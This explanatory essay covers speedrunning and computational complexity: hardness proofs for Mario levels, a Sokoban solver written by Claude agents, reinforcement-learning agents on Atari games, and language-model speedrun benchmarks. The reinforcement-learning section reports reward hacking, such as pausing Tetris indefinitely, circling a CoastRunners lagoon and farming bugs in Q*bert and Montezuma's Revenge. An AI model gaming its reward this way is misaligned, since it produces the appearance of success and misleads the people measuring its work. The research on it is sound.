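1. At the start, a block contains a Super Mushroom, which makes Mario two tiles tall and lets him break bricks. A wall of bricks in front of the goal stops any player who didn't take it.
2. Mario comes to two shafts. He drops down one to make x true or the other to make x false, and he can't jump back up.
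3. His path then visits every clause that this choice makes true. At each one he hits a block from below, which releases a Star into a chamber above. The Star bounces around there until he collects it. The path leads on to two shafts for y, and later to two for z.
4. After the last variable, Mario has to walk through all three chambers. Rotating bars of fire block each one, and he can pass them only during the few seconds of invincibility that a Star gives him.

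Suppose the player makes x and y true and z false. Choosing x releases the Star in the first chamber, y releases those in the first and second, and "not z" releases only the one in the second. The third chamber has no Star, so Mario can't get through. If the player makes z true instead, this releases the Star in the third chamber, because z is in the third clause, and Mario can reach the goal. In general, the level can be completed exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

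Some of these paths have to cross on a flat level, and Mario must not be able to switch from one to the other. He crosses from left to right by letting a Goomba shrink him, walking through a gap one tile high, and picking up another mushroom on the far side. He crosses from bottom to top by breaking bricks above him, which he can do only while big, and big Mario doesn't fit through the side gaps. The broken bricks leave an opening from the horizontal path to the vertical one, but this is harmless because the player never needs the horizontal path after the vertical one.

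The number of crossings grows at most roughly with the square of the number of paths, so a program can build the level quickly even for a large formula. An efficient method for deciding whether a run exists, if it worked on every Mario level, would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently, and through 3-SAT every problem in NP. Finding the fastest run is at least as hard, because a program that always found it would also show whether any run exists.

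Aloupis and colleagues assume that the game works as its designers intended, without major glitches, which limits how well their proof applies to speedruns. The wall trick behind the flagpole glitch lets Mario enter walls at least two tiles high, so a player who can do it need not keep to the shafts and chambers.

### Easier and harder versions of the same game

The proof also assumes that the screen covers the entire level, whereas the real game shows a small part of the level and discards almost everything outside it. *Super Mario Bros. Is Harder/Easier than We Thought* (Demaine, Viglietta and Williams, 2016) showed how much the game's computational difficulty depends on such details.

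| Objects off the screen | Level file | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, with a fixed screen size and a fixed limit on moving objects | Lists every tile | Finish one level or the whole game | Polynomial time |
| Forgotten or remembered | Abbreviates repeated tiles and repeated levels | Finish the whole game | Weakly NP-hard |
| Remembered | Lists every tile | Finish one level | PSPACE-complete |

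The polynomial-time version is closest to the real game. Its state consists of the screen's position in the level, a few objects on the screen, the random number, and some information about castle mazes. The number of states grows only polynomially with the level's size, so breadth-first search can find the fastest way to the flagpole in polynomial time. Known glitches don't affect this result.

A method that is efficient in this sense can still be useless. The screen in the 2016 model is 16 tiles (256 pixels) wide and high, and with 16 sub-pixels per pixel in each direction, an object can be in 4,096 × 4,096 = 2²⁴ positions. The game allows six moving objects, including Mario, which gives up to 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³, before counting speeds and random numbers. That is far too many to search, even though doubling the length of the level only doubles the number.

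The second row of the table differs only in how the file describes the level. The real game can store a run of up to 16 coins as compactly as a single coin. Without that limit, a few digits can describe a corridor of a million tiles. The proof uses the Knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose items with at least a certain total value and at most a certain total weight. Each item becomes a stretch of corridor. Mario can walk through it, which takes time but earns coins, or skip it through a pipe. The clock limits his total time, and he loses a life in each later level, so he needs enough coins to earn the extra lives. The levels are only two blocks high, and Mario never has to jump. "Weakly" means that the difficulty comes from huge numbers. If the times and coin counts are small, a standard method solves Knapsack quickly.

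To prove PSPACE-completeness, Demaine, Viglietta and Williams built a door that stays open or closed until Mario switches it. A Spiny, an enemy that Mario can't kill in these levels, walks back and forth in one half of a tunnel and blocks the path there. Mario can hit a brick from below at the right moment to bounce the Spiny into the other half, which opens the first path and blocks the second.

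With enough doors, a level can encode formulas that include "for every value of x". The player must then go through the level again for each combination of those values, so twenty such variables require 2²⁰ (1,048,576) passes. Even the fastest input file can therefore be exponentially longer than the description of the level. Replaying a file that long is not a quick check, so the problem probably lies outside NP.

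These levels also withstand the glitches known in 2016. They have no walls two tiles high, and an extra bar of fire kills Mario if he tries a known trick for jumping through a brick. The researchers built and tested the gadgets in modified copies of the NES game. A new glitch could still break a gadget, and the proof would then need a replacement.

*Computational Complexity of Game Boy Games* (Tirmazi, Tirmazi and Tran, 2024) proves that generalized versions of *Donkey Kong*, *Wario Land*, *Harvest Moon GB* and *Mole Mania* are NP-hard.

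### Levels that no program can decide

All the versions above limit how many enemies a level of a given size can hold. In *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels*, Demaine, Hall and colleagues (2024) proved that the four *New Super Mario Bros.* games and both *Super Mario Maker* games are undecidable without that limit and the time limit. The original *Super Mario Bros.* is not among them, although one of the styles in *Super Mario Maker* imitates it.

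The proof turns a level into a computer whose counters store numbers as groups of Goombas, so seven Goombas represent the number 7. One path through a counter adds Goombas, another removes them, and a third lets Mario pass only if there are none. Two such counters can carry out any computation, given suitable instructions. The goal is reachable exactly when the computation stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always predict whether another program will stop.

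For *New Super Mario Bros. Wii*, the team built a computer with eight counters inside a one-screen level. The computer can run any program if the counters start at the right values. The real game prevents this because it has a timer and its pipes stop producing Goombas when eight are on the screen. A real Wii also has finite memory, so the argument about a finite map applies to it.

A brute-force search that tries every input sequence in order of length will find a solution to any level that has one, because a solution is finite. If the level has no solution, the search runs forever, and any fixed method for proving that no solution exists will fail on some unsolvable levels.

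### What follows for speedrunners

No efficient method can solve every level in the NP-hard versions unless P equals NP, or in the PSPACE-complete versions unless P equals PSPACE, which would be even more surprising. No method at all can solve every level in the undecidable versions, and this doesn't depend on any open question.

This hardness limits beam search, which keeps only the states with the best scores. In the 3-SAT level, a wrong choice of shaft doesn't lower the score until Mario reaches a chamber without a Star, and by then the program may have discarded the right choice. A better scoring function can fix this for a particular level. But unless P equals NP, no scoring function that a program can calculate quickly will guide a beam of reasonable size to a solution on every solvable level.

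These proofs don't show that any level Nintendo sold is hard. MIT News makes this point about the 2016 paper, which proves only that people can build hard levels from the game's parts. The game's own levels are a finite collection, and finding the fastest run through them may be easy, hard or hopeless for reasons the theorems don't cover. The theorems therefore can't help an author decide whether to keep searching level 8-4 for a way to save another frame.

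Sokoban, a 1982 puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto goals, shows how the worst case can differ from the levels people play. Theorists proved it PSPACE-complete in 1997, but a program called Soksolv solves most levels in two standard collections, one of 3,272 levels and one of 10,043 (Healey 2026, *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*). With ten minutes per level, Soksolv beats Festival, its leading rival, by 10 levels in the smaller collection and 18 in the larger. It also solved 24 levels that no program had solved before.

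The levels have 16 boxes on average and take about 160 pushes. With roughly 16 possible pushes at each step, that would give more than 10¹⁹² sequences. Soksolv avoids nearly all of them. It counts only pushes, since walking changes nothing important, and treats two positions as the same if the boxes are on the same squares and the worker can reach the same area. In one small example, this reduces 56 sequences of three pushes to 12 positions. The program also detects many unsolvable positions, such as those with a box stuck in a corner away from any goal. On one level, a box can never reach a goal from 19 of the 69 floor squares.

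Healey wrote none of the code by hand. A main session of Claude and about 430 subagents worked on it for 14 days, using 15,000 processor-hours for research and testing. A separate program, which the agents weren't allowed to edit, replayed every solution move by move. Healey also tested each new rule for discarding positions against 2,632 known solutions, which caught two rules that would have discarded good solutions. The test can't prove the remaining rules are safe, but a mistake in them can only make Soksolv miss a solution, because the replay would catch any false one.

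Soksolv's success shows that a PSPACE-completeness proof is a poor reason to give up on a particular set of levels, but it doesn't carry over directly to speedruns. Soksolv only has to find a solution, while a TAS author wants the fastest one. Sokoban also has no clock, enemies or sub-pixels, so many more of its positions are equivalent.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An NP-hardness proof doesn't establish how slow the best method must be. For more exact limits, theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables, where c is a positive constant.

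In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-found algorithms that refute it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the new running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c works for all n. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would be faster than the best older methods for general 3-SAT only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

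Running-time limits that assumed ETH are no longer supported, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The NP-hardness, PSPACE-completeness and undecidability theorems for games still hold because they never depended on ETH. P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow confirmed in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026).

Many of the lost limits still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under this hypothesis, no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this.

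Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s, counting both variables and clauses, into a level of size L = s², as might happen in a Mario level because of the crossings. A method that solved such levels in 2^(L^0.4) steps would solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.8), which would contradict the older hypothesis. A method that took 2^(√L / log L) steps would contradict ETH but not the older hypothesis. The lower bound is therefore slightly weaker under the older hypothesis, but the difference doesn't matter to anyone searching for a faster run.

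An answer to P versus NP might not make much practical difference. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that if they differ, programs may still do well on the problems people care about. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that a new 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the method that practical solvers use.

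## Experiments with learning agents and the exploits they found

JaffarPlus searches with rules that its user writes for each game. In reinforcement learning (RL), the programmer supplies a numerical reward, and an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible. Much of this research uses Atari 2600 games, which run in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual setup. The agent sees the screen, normally as a few small, consecutive grey images, but not the console's memory. It chooses an input every fourth or fifth frame. Its reward is the change in the game's score, and it plays each game from the beginning without reloading. A TAS author, by contrast, watches memory, can change the input on every frame, reloads at will and wants to finish early. TAS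 authors also hope to find exploits. Most RL researchers don't, and they tend to filter out any that an agent finds because exploits inflate the score.

### Memorized inputs and sticky actions

An Atari game in this emulator starts in the same state every time, so an agent can score well by memorizing a good list of inputs. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, whose output is essentially an input file. The Brute stores everything it has tried as a tree that branches at each input. Because the game is deterministic, one trial of an input at a given point is enough to learn its effect. The program calculates the value of each branch by working backwards from the results. It follows the best path found so far, but occasionally tries a random input in case there is a better path.

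They compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to estimate from the screen how much reward each input will bring. Both programs played for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games. "Sticky" refers to a change in the emulator.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
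| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five games. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Sticky actions are the remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed. On each frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new input and repeats the previous one. The chance that a new input arrives exactly k frames late is therefore

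0.75 × 0.25ᵏ

and the average delay is a third of a frame. That hardly affects an agent that reacts to what it sees, but a memorized list soon goes wrong. If a list contains 20 button changes that must each happen on an exact frame, the chance that all of them arrive on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Researchers had tried to prevent memorization by making the agent wait up to 30 frames at the start. Machado and colleagues objected that the game is still deterministic after the wait, so programs like the Brute continue to do well, and that the wait has no effect in *Freeway*. They also noted that an agent could still exploit bugs with perfectly timed inputs, and gave *Q\*bert* as an example.

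The emulator wasn't perfectly deterministic. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* counted the first 10,000 states of each game by two methods that should always agree. Even with a corrected emulator, the counts differed for 10 of the 103 games.

### Loopholes in the reward

Some exploits that agents have found are loopholes in the reward, where the game works as its makers intended but the agent collects reward without doing what the programmer had in mind. Others are bugs in the game's code. A bug can be fixed by correcting the code, but closing a loophole requires a change to the reward or the rules.

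In 2013, Tom Murphy released two programs for NES games, learnfun and playfun. learnfun analyzes a recording of a person playing and looks for values in memory that tend to go up. In *Super Mario Bros.*, according to *Automated Game Design Learning*, these are roughly the world and level numbers and then Mario's horizontal position. learnfun also collects short sequences of button presses from the recording, and playfun searches for combinations of them that raise the values. In *Tetris*, playfun found a well-known loophole that didn't rely on a bug in the game. When it was about to lose, it paused the game and left it paused, because pausing kept the game from getting worse and the search had found nothing better.

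In December 2016, OpenAI reported a similar result from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. An RL agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

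Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found several loopholes with an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s. Their program makes 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, lets each copy play, and combines the best 50 into the next version. In *Q\*bert*, where the hero hops around a pyramid of cubes, one network stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but the points for the dead enemy earned a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick. In *Alien*, another network picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where new enemies appear, but it couldn't detect when the invincibility had run out.

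Some behaviors are harder to classify as exploits or legitimate play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a key in the first room reappears after a while. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, report that some of their best agents walk back and forth in the next room until the key reappears, which can be quicker than fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan consider the reappearing key a feature of the game, since some levels can't be finished without using it more than once.

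### Faults in the game program

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found a fault in *Q\*bert*. A network finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The second level never began, and the platforms started to blink while the score climbed to nearly a million, for reasons the researchers didn't know. The trick worked in only 8 of 30 test games, which differed only in how long the network had to wait at the start. Three training runs with the same settings ended with average scores of about 263,000, 17,000 and 5,000. Eight games at nearly a million each would account for almost all of the first average, so probably only one run found the fault.

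Two more faults come from *Montezuma's Revenge*, long a standard test because it gives points so rarely. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that to earn the first points, a player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb up a ladder and take a key. DQN, which explores by occasionally choosing a random input, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

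Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, approached the problem much as a TAS author would. Their program keeps an archive of savestates and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a state from the archive, with a preference for those that seem promising, such as ones it has seldom visited.
2. Reload it.
3. Press buttons at random for 100 decisions, or 400 frames, repeating the previous input 95% of the time.
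4. Shrink each new screen to 11 × 8 grey pixels. If no state in the archive looks the same at that resolution, add this one. If one does, keep whichever has the higher score or, at equal scores, the shorter list of inputs.

This phase uses no neural network, and the list of inputs it produces works only if the game is deterministic. A second phase trains a network to play reliably when the game varies. It starts the network near the end of a recorded list and moves the starting point back as the network improves. This worked in only 40% of attempts with a single recording, but in all five attempts with ten recordings at once.

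The second phase is rather like live players learning a route from a TAS, and it can likewise fail if the route is too hard to repeat. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of crossing a busy highway. With savestates, the program will eventually find a way to run between the cars, which is shorter than using the bridge, but no network could learn to do that reliably.

The first phase finished level 1 in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those 57, the highest score came from a bug called the treasure room curse. Normally, a player who finishes a level spends a short time in a treasure room before the next level. With the curse, the player never leaves, and gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed the recordings that used the bug before the second phase, and the trained networks then averaged 43,763 points, almost four times the previous best. When the researchers also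 gave the program the hero's position, room, level and keys, the average was 666,474. One network scored 18,003,200 over 1,441 levels, compared with a human record of 1,219,200.

Players already knew about the curse. Atari Compendium's *MONTEZUMA'S REVENGE* credits it to Enrique Rodriguez and explains that a player can trigger it by entering the treasure room and pushing against the right-hand side until the music stops.

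Mhammedi and Cohan found a different bug in the same game and describe it as previously undocumented. Their program, GowU, runs groups of copies of the game in parallel. Each copy holds a random input for a short time, with occasional random changes. When the hero dies in one copy, the program replaces that copy with the surviving one that has the most points. If several are tied, it picks the one whose screen differs most from those seen so far, as measured by a neural network trained on them. Unlike Go-Explore in 2019, GowU explores with sticky actions switched on.

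The bug is in the middle room of each level, where a skull rolls along a platform. If the hero jumps left from the rope on the right and touches the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The hero can repeat this forever because the key in the first room comes back. Mhammedi and Cohan had to block the bug to get any further. Whenever the hero scored, their program treated the hero as dead if the screen showed that room and something had just moved quickly near the rope. With the bug blocked, the final networks averaged 196,312 points without the extra information that Go-Explore's best networks had needed.

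### How many were new, and how deep they went

| Find | Kind | Known before? | Input needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing *Tetris* | Loophole | Any player can pause | One button |
| Circling in *CoastRunners* | Loophole | Unclear | Steering in a loop |
| Luring the enemy in *Q\*bert* | Loophole | Unclear | One jump when the enemy is close |
| Blinking platforms in *Q\*bert* | Fault | Possibly | Unknown, but sensitive to the start |
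| Treasure room curse | Fault | Yes | Holding one direction |
| Skull platform and key | Fault | Not documented | One jump from a rope |

Only the last find seems likely to be new, and even though it was "undocumented", a player may have seen it and never written it down. The *Q\*bert* bug may have been new to players, but researchers may already have known about it. Machado and colleagues mentioned a bug in that game in 2017, which they had heard about from another researcher, Ziyu Wang, and it could be the same one. Novelty hardly matters for the loopholes, because a player could have thought of most of them but had no reason to.

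A glitch can be deep because it needs many exactly timed inputs or because it needs a long setup. For the flagpole glitch in *Super Mario Bros.*, the player has to change buttons on four exact frames after Mario lands on the right pixel, and some of those frames are only two or three apart. The parallel universes of *Super Mario 64* require 12 hours of preparation.

The curse and the key bug are shallow by the first measure. In the key bug, getting from the rope to the platform takes about four of the agent's decisions, or 16 frames. The average branching factor at the start of *Montezuma's Revenge* is 1.45. If it is similar in the middle room, only about 1,200 different states are reachable within those 16 frames. A search program that began on the rope with a key would then find the bug almost at once, but reaching the rope with a key is the difficult part.

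The *Q\*bert* fault might lie deeper in the search tree, but nobody can say how deep without knowing its cause. The game's branching factor is only 1.03, so an exhaustive search of a million states would cover roughly 300 to 400 frames, which might be enough to find the shortest input that starts the blinking.

These finds are a biased sample of what the agents ran into. The researchers noticed all three faults because they give large numbers of points. An agent that slipped through a wall and gained nothing would not have shown up in the results. Speedrunners collect such glitches in case they prove useful, which is partly why a fan wiki lists 237 of them for four Mario games.

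### Why the agents' finds were shallow

One explanation is that rewards were too rare for agents to reach the interesting places. The experiments with *Montezuma's Revenge* support this strongly. DQN never earned a point. Go-Explore had the same reward and pressed buttons at random, but it kept a record of where it had been, and most of the runs that finished the first level triggered the curse. Reloading is not enough by itself, because the program also needs a way to identify states worth returning to. When Mhammedi and Cohan replaced GowU's measure of unfamiliarity with random selection of survivors, it could still reload, but it didn't finish the first level.

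How the program measures progress also affects its use of exploits. Go-Explore spent less time on the curse when it was given the level number, because it then prioritized savestates from the highest level reached. This is the nearest thing to a controlled test of how the goal affects an exploit, since the game and its points stayed the same, although the program also grouped states differently.

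Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, tested whether savestates are necessary. In one version, a neural network had to play its way back to a promising state instead of reloading it. Given extra information about the game, this version averaged 97,728 points, while networks trained from the savestate version averaged 1,731,645. Both scores were far above the 11,618 of earlier methods, so an agent can do well without savestates, though they help a great deal. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two versions trained their networks. The scores also don't show which version would find more glitches.

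Random inputs and coarse timing severely limit what an agent can find. In the same study, inputs chosen by the trained network led to over four times as many new situations as random ones. Random input has almost no chance of finding a trick like the flagpole glitch. Go-Explore picks a new input 5% of the time from 18 possibilities, so the chance of a particular change at a given decision is 1 in 360, and the chance of four such changes is about 1 in 17 billion. Saving after each correct change would reduce this to about 1,440 attempts, but only if the archive kept the states in between. At 11 × 8 pixels, a hero who has moved forward a fraction of a pixel looks the same as before, so the program discards one of the two states. An agent that decides every four frames couldn't enter the flagpole inputs at all.

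Sticky actions, on the other hand, explain little. Four exactly timed input changes would still all succeed 32% of the time, and GowU found its bug despite sticky actions. Stronger evidence comes from DQN, which could have used exactly timed tricks in the deterministic games. Its scores barely changed when sticky actions made such tricks unreliable, so it evidently hadn't been relying on any, at least in those five games.

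The usual limit on a game is 400,000 frames, or 1 hour 51 minutes, which must rule out some glitches, such as any that need 12 hours of preparation. When Ecoffet and colleagues lifted the limit in 2020, one network played for the equivalent of about 58 hours and frequently passed 40 million points, but they report no new kind of exploit from it. Removing the limit gives an agent time for a long setup but doesn't give it a reason to begin one.

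None of these experiments isolates the effect of access to memory or code. playfun could read memory and still paused *Tetris*, which shows only that access isn't sufficient. Mhammedi and Cohan edited memory themselves to stop the 20-minute clock in *Pitfall!* while GowU explored. They kept resetting it to 19:59 because setting it to exactly 20:00 or 0:00 had unintended side effects. For Atari games played with a joystick, the 128 bytes of memory are the complete state, so it would be easy to run the same agent once with the screen and once with memory and count the glitches. The same test wouldn't work for code, because a neural network that maps pictures to buttons can't use a disassembly.

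It is also doubtful that the agents simply played less. Each of Go-Explore's 100 runs lasted 1.2 billion frames, or 231 days of play at normal speed. Together they amount to 63 years of *Montezuma's Revenge*, though much of that was the same opening repeated in every run. Luck still matters, as the three unequal runs of *Q\*bert* show, and more runs would probably find more faults of the same sort. But they wouldn't find a glitch whose intermediate states the program always discards.

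### Whether the comparison is fair

Players of *Super Mario Bros.* have had forty years, purpose-built emulators, a disassembly and each other's notes. In the runs that finished the first level, Go-Explore needed an average of 10.8 hours on one 22-processor machine, and the evolution strategy trained for the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors. By comparison, three program faults are a respectable by-product of experiments that weren't designed to find any. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that such programs could be commercially valuable for finding bugs before a game is released.

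Much of this is right, but the players' advantages are smaller than they look. The agents fit a great deal of playing time into a short period. Players also didn't find everything by reading source code. They found the warp glitch in the SNES version of *Prince of Persia* by playing, and learned to control it by trying one spot after another.

The objection does defeat any claim that learning agents can't find deep glitches, because these experiments barely gave them the chance. A fairer test would let the agent choose an input on every frame, keep states that differ in memory even if they look alike, and reward the agent for reaching places that normal movement can't. Zhan and colleagues partly met this standard by comparing their exploration programs with human volunteers, most of whom had never played the game. Both groups explored instead of chasing points. But the volunteers didn't reload,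 and the comparison measured how much of the game each group saw, not how many glitches it found. The programs also couldn't read the game's code, which an agent built on a language model can do.

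## Language-model agents given the speedrunner's tools

A language model can read a game's manual, its players' guides and sometimes its code, and it can write its own search programs. An agent is such a model connected to tools that carry out its decisions and return the results. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested about ten of these agents on finishing games as fast as possible. In most of the experiments, the agent works as a TAS author does, with a complete list of inputs that it can edit and replay.

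### Nine games and three settings

The agents play short parts of nine games. Five are commercial: the first levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and *Super Mario Land*, a track in *Mario Kart 64*, *Pokémon Blue* up to the first gym badge, and *Civilization* up to turn 10. Three are open-source games with far fewer published routes: *SuperTux* (like *Mario*), *Tuxemon* (like *Pokémon*) and *SuperTuxKart* (like *Mario Kart*). The ninth is a maze called *Astray*.

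The models include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6, along with several that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Each model's score on a game is

100 × (agent's frames) / (frames in the live record)

so 100 means matching the best human and 200 means taking twice as long.

There are three settings:

- **Online.** The agent looks at the current frame and chooses the next input or a short sequence of inputs.
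- **Offline from scratch.** The agent writes a whole input list without an example to start from. After each submission it learns on which frame the run reached the goal, or how far the run got if it failed. It usually has 200 turns.
- **Offline from a seed.** The agent gets the same feedback but begins with a run that already reaches the goal. ("Seed" here means a starting run and has nothing to do with random numbers.)

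The offline agents receive no images of the game. They are in effect making a TAS, but they are scored against live players. This is a lenient standard because a good TAS is usually faster than the live record.

### Playing from the screen

Online, only three models earned the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6-sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140. The live record is about 40,435 frames, so their scores, as percentages of the record, are roughly 396, 701 and 1,180. Kimi K3 got stuck around the point where Professor Oak hands over the Pokédex.

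Even the best of these runs contains serious mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, Fujinuma and colleagues report that Opus 5's whole team fainted twice, once in a forest and once in the gym, and that this explains much of the lost time.

### Editing a whole run

Opus 5's run then became the seed for *Pokémon* in the offline setting. No model shortened it by more than 1%, although avoiding either defeat would have saved far more. Every model therefore scores close to 395 on this game, which mostly reflects how Opus 5 played online. The same problem affects other games, because an agent that never beats its seed receives the seed's score.

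*SuperTux* gives the clearest comparison between settings. Its seed was a 9,498-frame run that GPT-5.6-sol had played online. The last column comes from an experiment in which the agent could test up to 200 candidate runs per turn before submitting one.

| Model | From scratch | From the seed | From the seed, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | – |
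| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Judging from the percentages in the paper, the live record is about 1,727 frames. Five of the six models got fairly close to it from scratch but stayed near 9,000 frames when they started from the seed. The same effect was smaller in *Super Mario Land*, where Opus 5 finished the first level in 2,835 frames from scratch but took 5,385 when it started from a human player's 6,017-frame seed.

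Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that a slow starting route leads the agents to refine it instead of looking for another. This is odd for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could write a 1,918-frame run with no help. Discarding the starting route would have saved about 7,500 frames.

The experiment with extra tests suggests that the seed is only part of the problem. The models, seed and number of turns were the same, but the final runs were four to five times shorter. Changing something early in a 9,498-frame list usually breaks everything after it. An agent with one test per turn has only 200 chances to repair the damage, so it makes sense to stick to small, safe edits. With up to 40,000 tests, the agent can break the run many times and still have tests left to repair it. A note on a graph in the earlier version attributes one large improvement to removing ten failed lives from the starting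 run, which requires no new trick but does mean redoing everything that follows.

The paper gives no results for starting from scratch with extra tests, so it is unclear whether a slow seed still does harm when there are many tests. The number of tests mattered more than the choice of model. With tests, the worst of the four models took 21% longer than the best, while removing the tests made each model at least four times slower.

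GLM 5.2 had the largest budget, on *Super Mario Land*. It tested about 220,000 runs in 114 hours and reached 2,314 frames, within 3% of the live record. That is more than the 40,000 tests that 200 in each of 200 turns would allow, but the earlier version describes the number of tests as unlimited. The model averaged about one test every two seconds, so it presumably wrote a script to generate most of the candidates. If so, it was doing what TAS authors do when they write a search program. The search was also slow. Even if every test had run for the full 6,017 frames of the seed, JaffarPlus would get through the total of about 1.3 billion frames in about 16 minutes at the speed it reached on *Pac-Man*.

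### Broken runs and missing tricks

Runs of longer games were harder to edit without breaking them. In *Tuxemon*, all ten models began with a working run of 105,400 frames, but four never submitted a version that still reached the gym. GLM 5.3 shortened the run by 6.9% and Grok 4.6 by 5.9%. In *SuperTuxKart*, the models started from a 168-second lap driven by a bot, and every model finished in 165 to 168 seconds, about 2.6 times the record time. In *Civilization*, no model saved any frames in 100 turns.

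The paper doesn't report any glitch or skip that an agent discovered. On *Mario Kart 64*, no model finished from scratch, and all the seeded runs stay on the ordinary road. The live record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track. Players have published it, so the models may well have read about it, but producing the exact inputs is much harder than knowing that the shortcut exists.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses a design that could separate these two abilities. It is based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, the agent gets the program behind one record and, in some conditions, a description of the improvement that led to the next record. In a similar test for *Mario Kart 64*, the agent would get a description of the shortcut and then try to drive it.

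Fujinuma and colleagues report varying the agents' access to the game itself only for *Astray*. In one condition, the agents could load the maze and simulate it on their own. In the other, they had neither the game nor its documentation. GPT-5.6-sol's run from scratch in this second condition took 2,338 frames, longer than the 1,697-frame seed. Each combination of model and condition ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

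### Starting from a TAS

Fujinuma and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6-sol a real TAS, Yliluoma's 2003 run of *Super Mario Bros.* After 200 turns, it had cut the run from 18,834 frames to 18,831.

The paper generously calls the 2003 run near-optimal. HappyLee's 2010 file takes 17,868 frames, so the agent found only 3 of the roughly 960 frames that players have since saved. The paper doesn't say where those three frames came from, but given the 21-frame rule, they were almost certainly in the last level. But 200 attempts is very few compared with the 9,739 rerecords in HappyLee's file, most of them presumably on short segments from a savestate.

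In a second experiment, an agent merged two fast runs from TASVideos and saved 26 frames over the faster one. If the same rule applied, the saving would be one 21-frame interval plus five frames in the last level. Merging is a useful skill, but it only requires tricks that the players had already put in one of the two files.

According to the earlier version of the paper, community files don't always replay in the researchers' setup, so someone has to adapt and check each one before running such a test.

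### Short programs instead of inputs

Language models did better against a community's records in *TIS-100*, a puzzle game about writing tiny programs. The player has twelve processors, each with two registers and room for 15 lines of code, and neighbouring processors must wait for each other to exchange values. The game scores a working program on the cycles it takes, the processors it uses and the instructions it contains, and lower is better for all three.

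Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the game and its manual, but not the public leaderboard on which players have been improving their programs for a decade. The models attempted 55 puzzles once each, with 10 minutes for an easy puzzle, 30 for a medium one and 45 for a hard one. They found 133 "new frontier points" on 18 of the puzzles. A program counts as a new frontier point if it passes 100,000 tests and no player's program ties or beats it on all three scores.

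Suppose players have one program with scores of 100 cycles, 5 processors and 20 instructions, and another with 80, 6 and 30. A new program with 90, 6 and 25 is a frontier point because it is faster than the first and shorter than the second, although it holds no record on any single score. Most of the 133 frontier points are probably compromises of this kind, since only three set outright records for cycles, and players may not have looked very hard for compromises.

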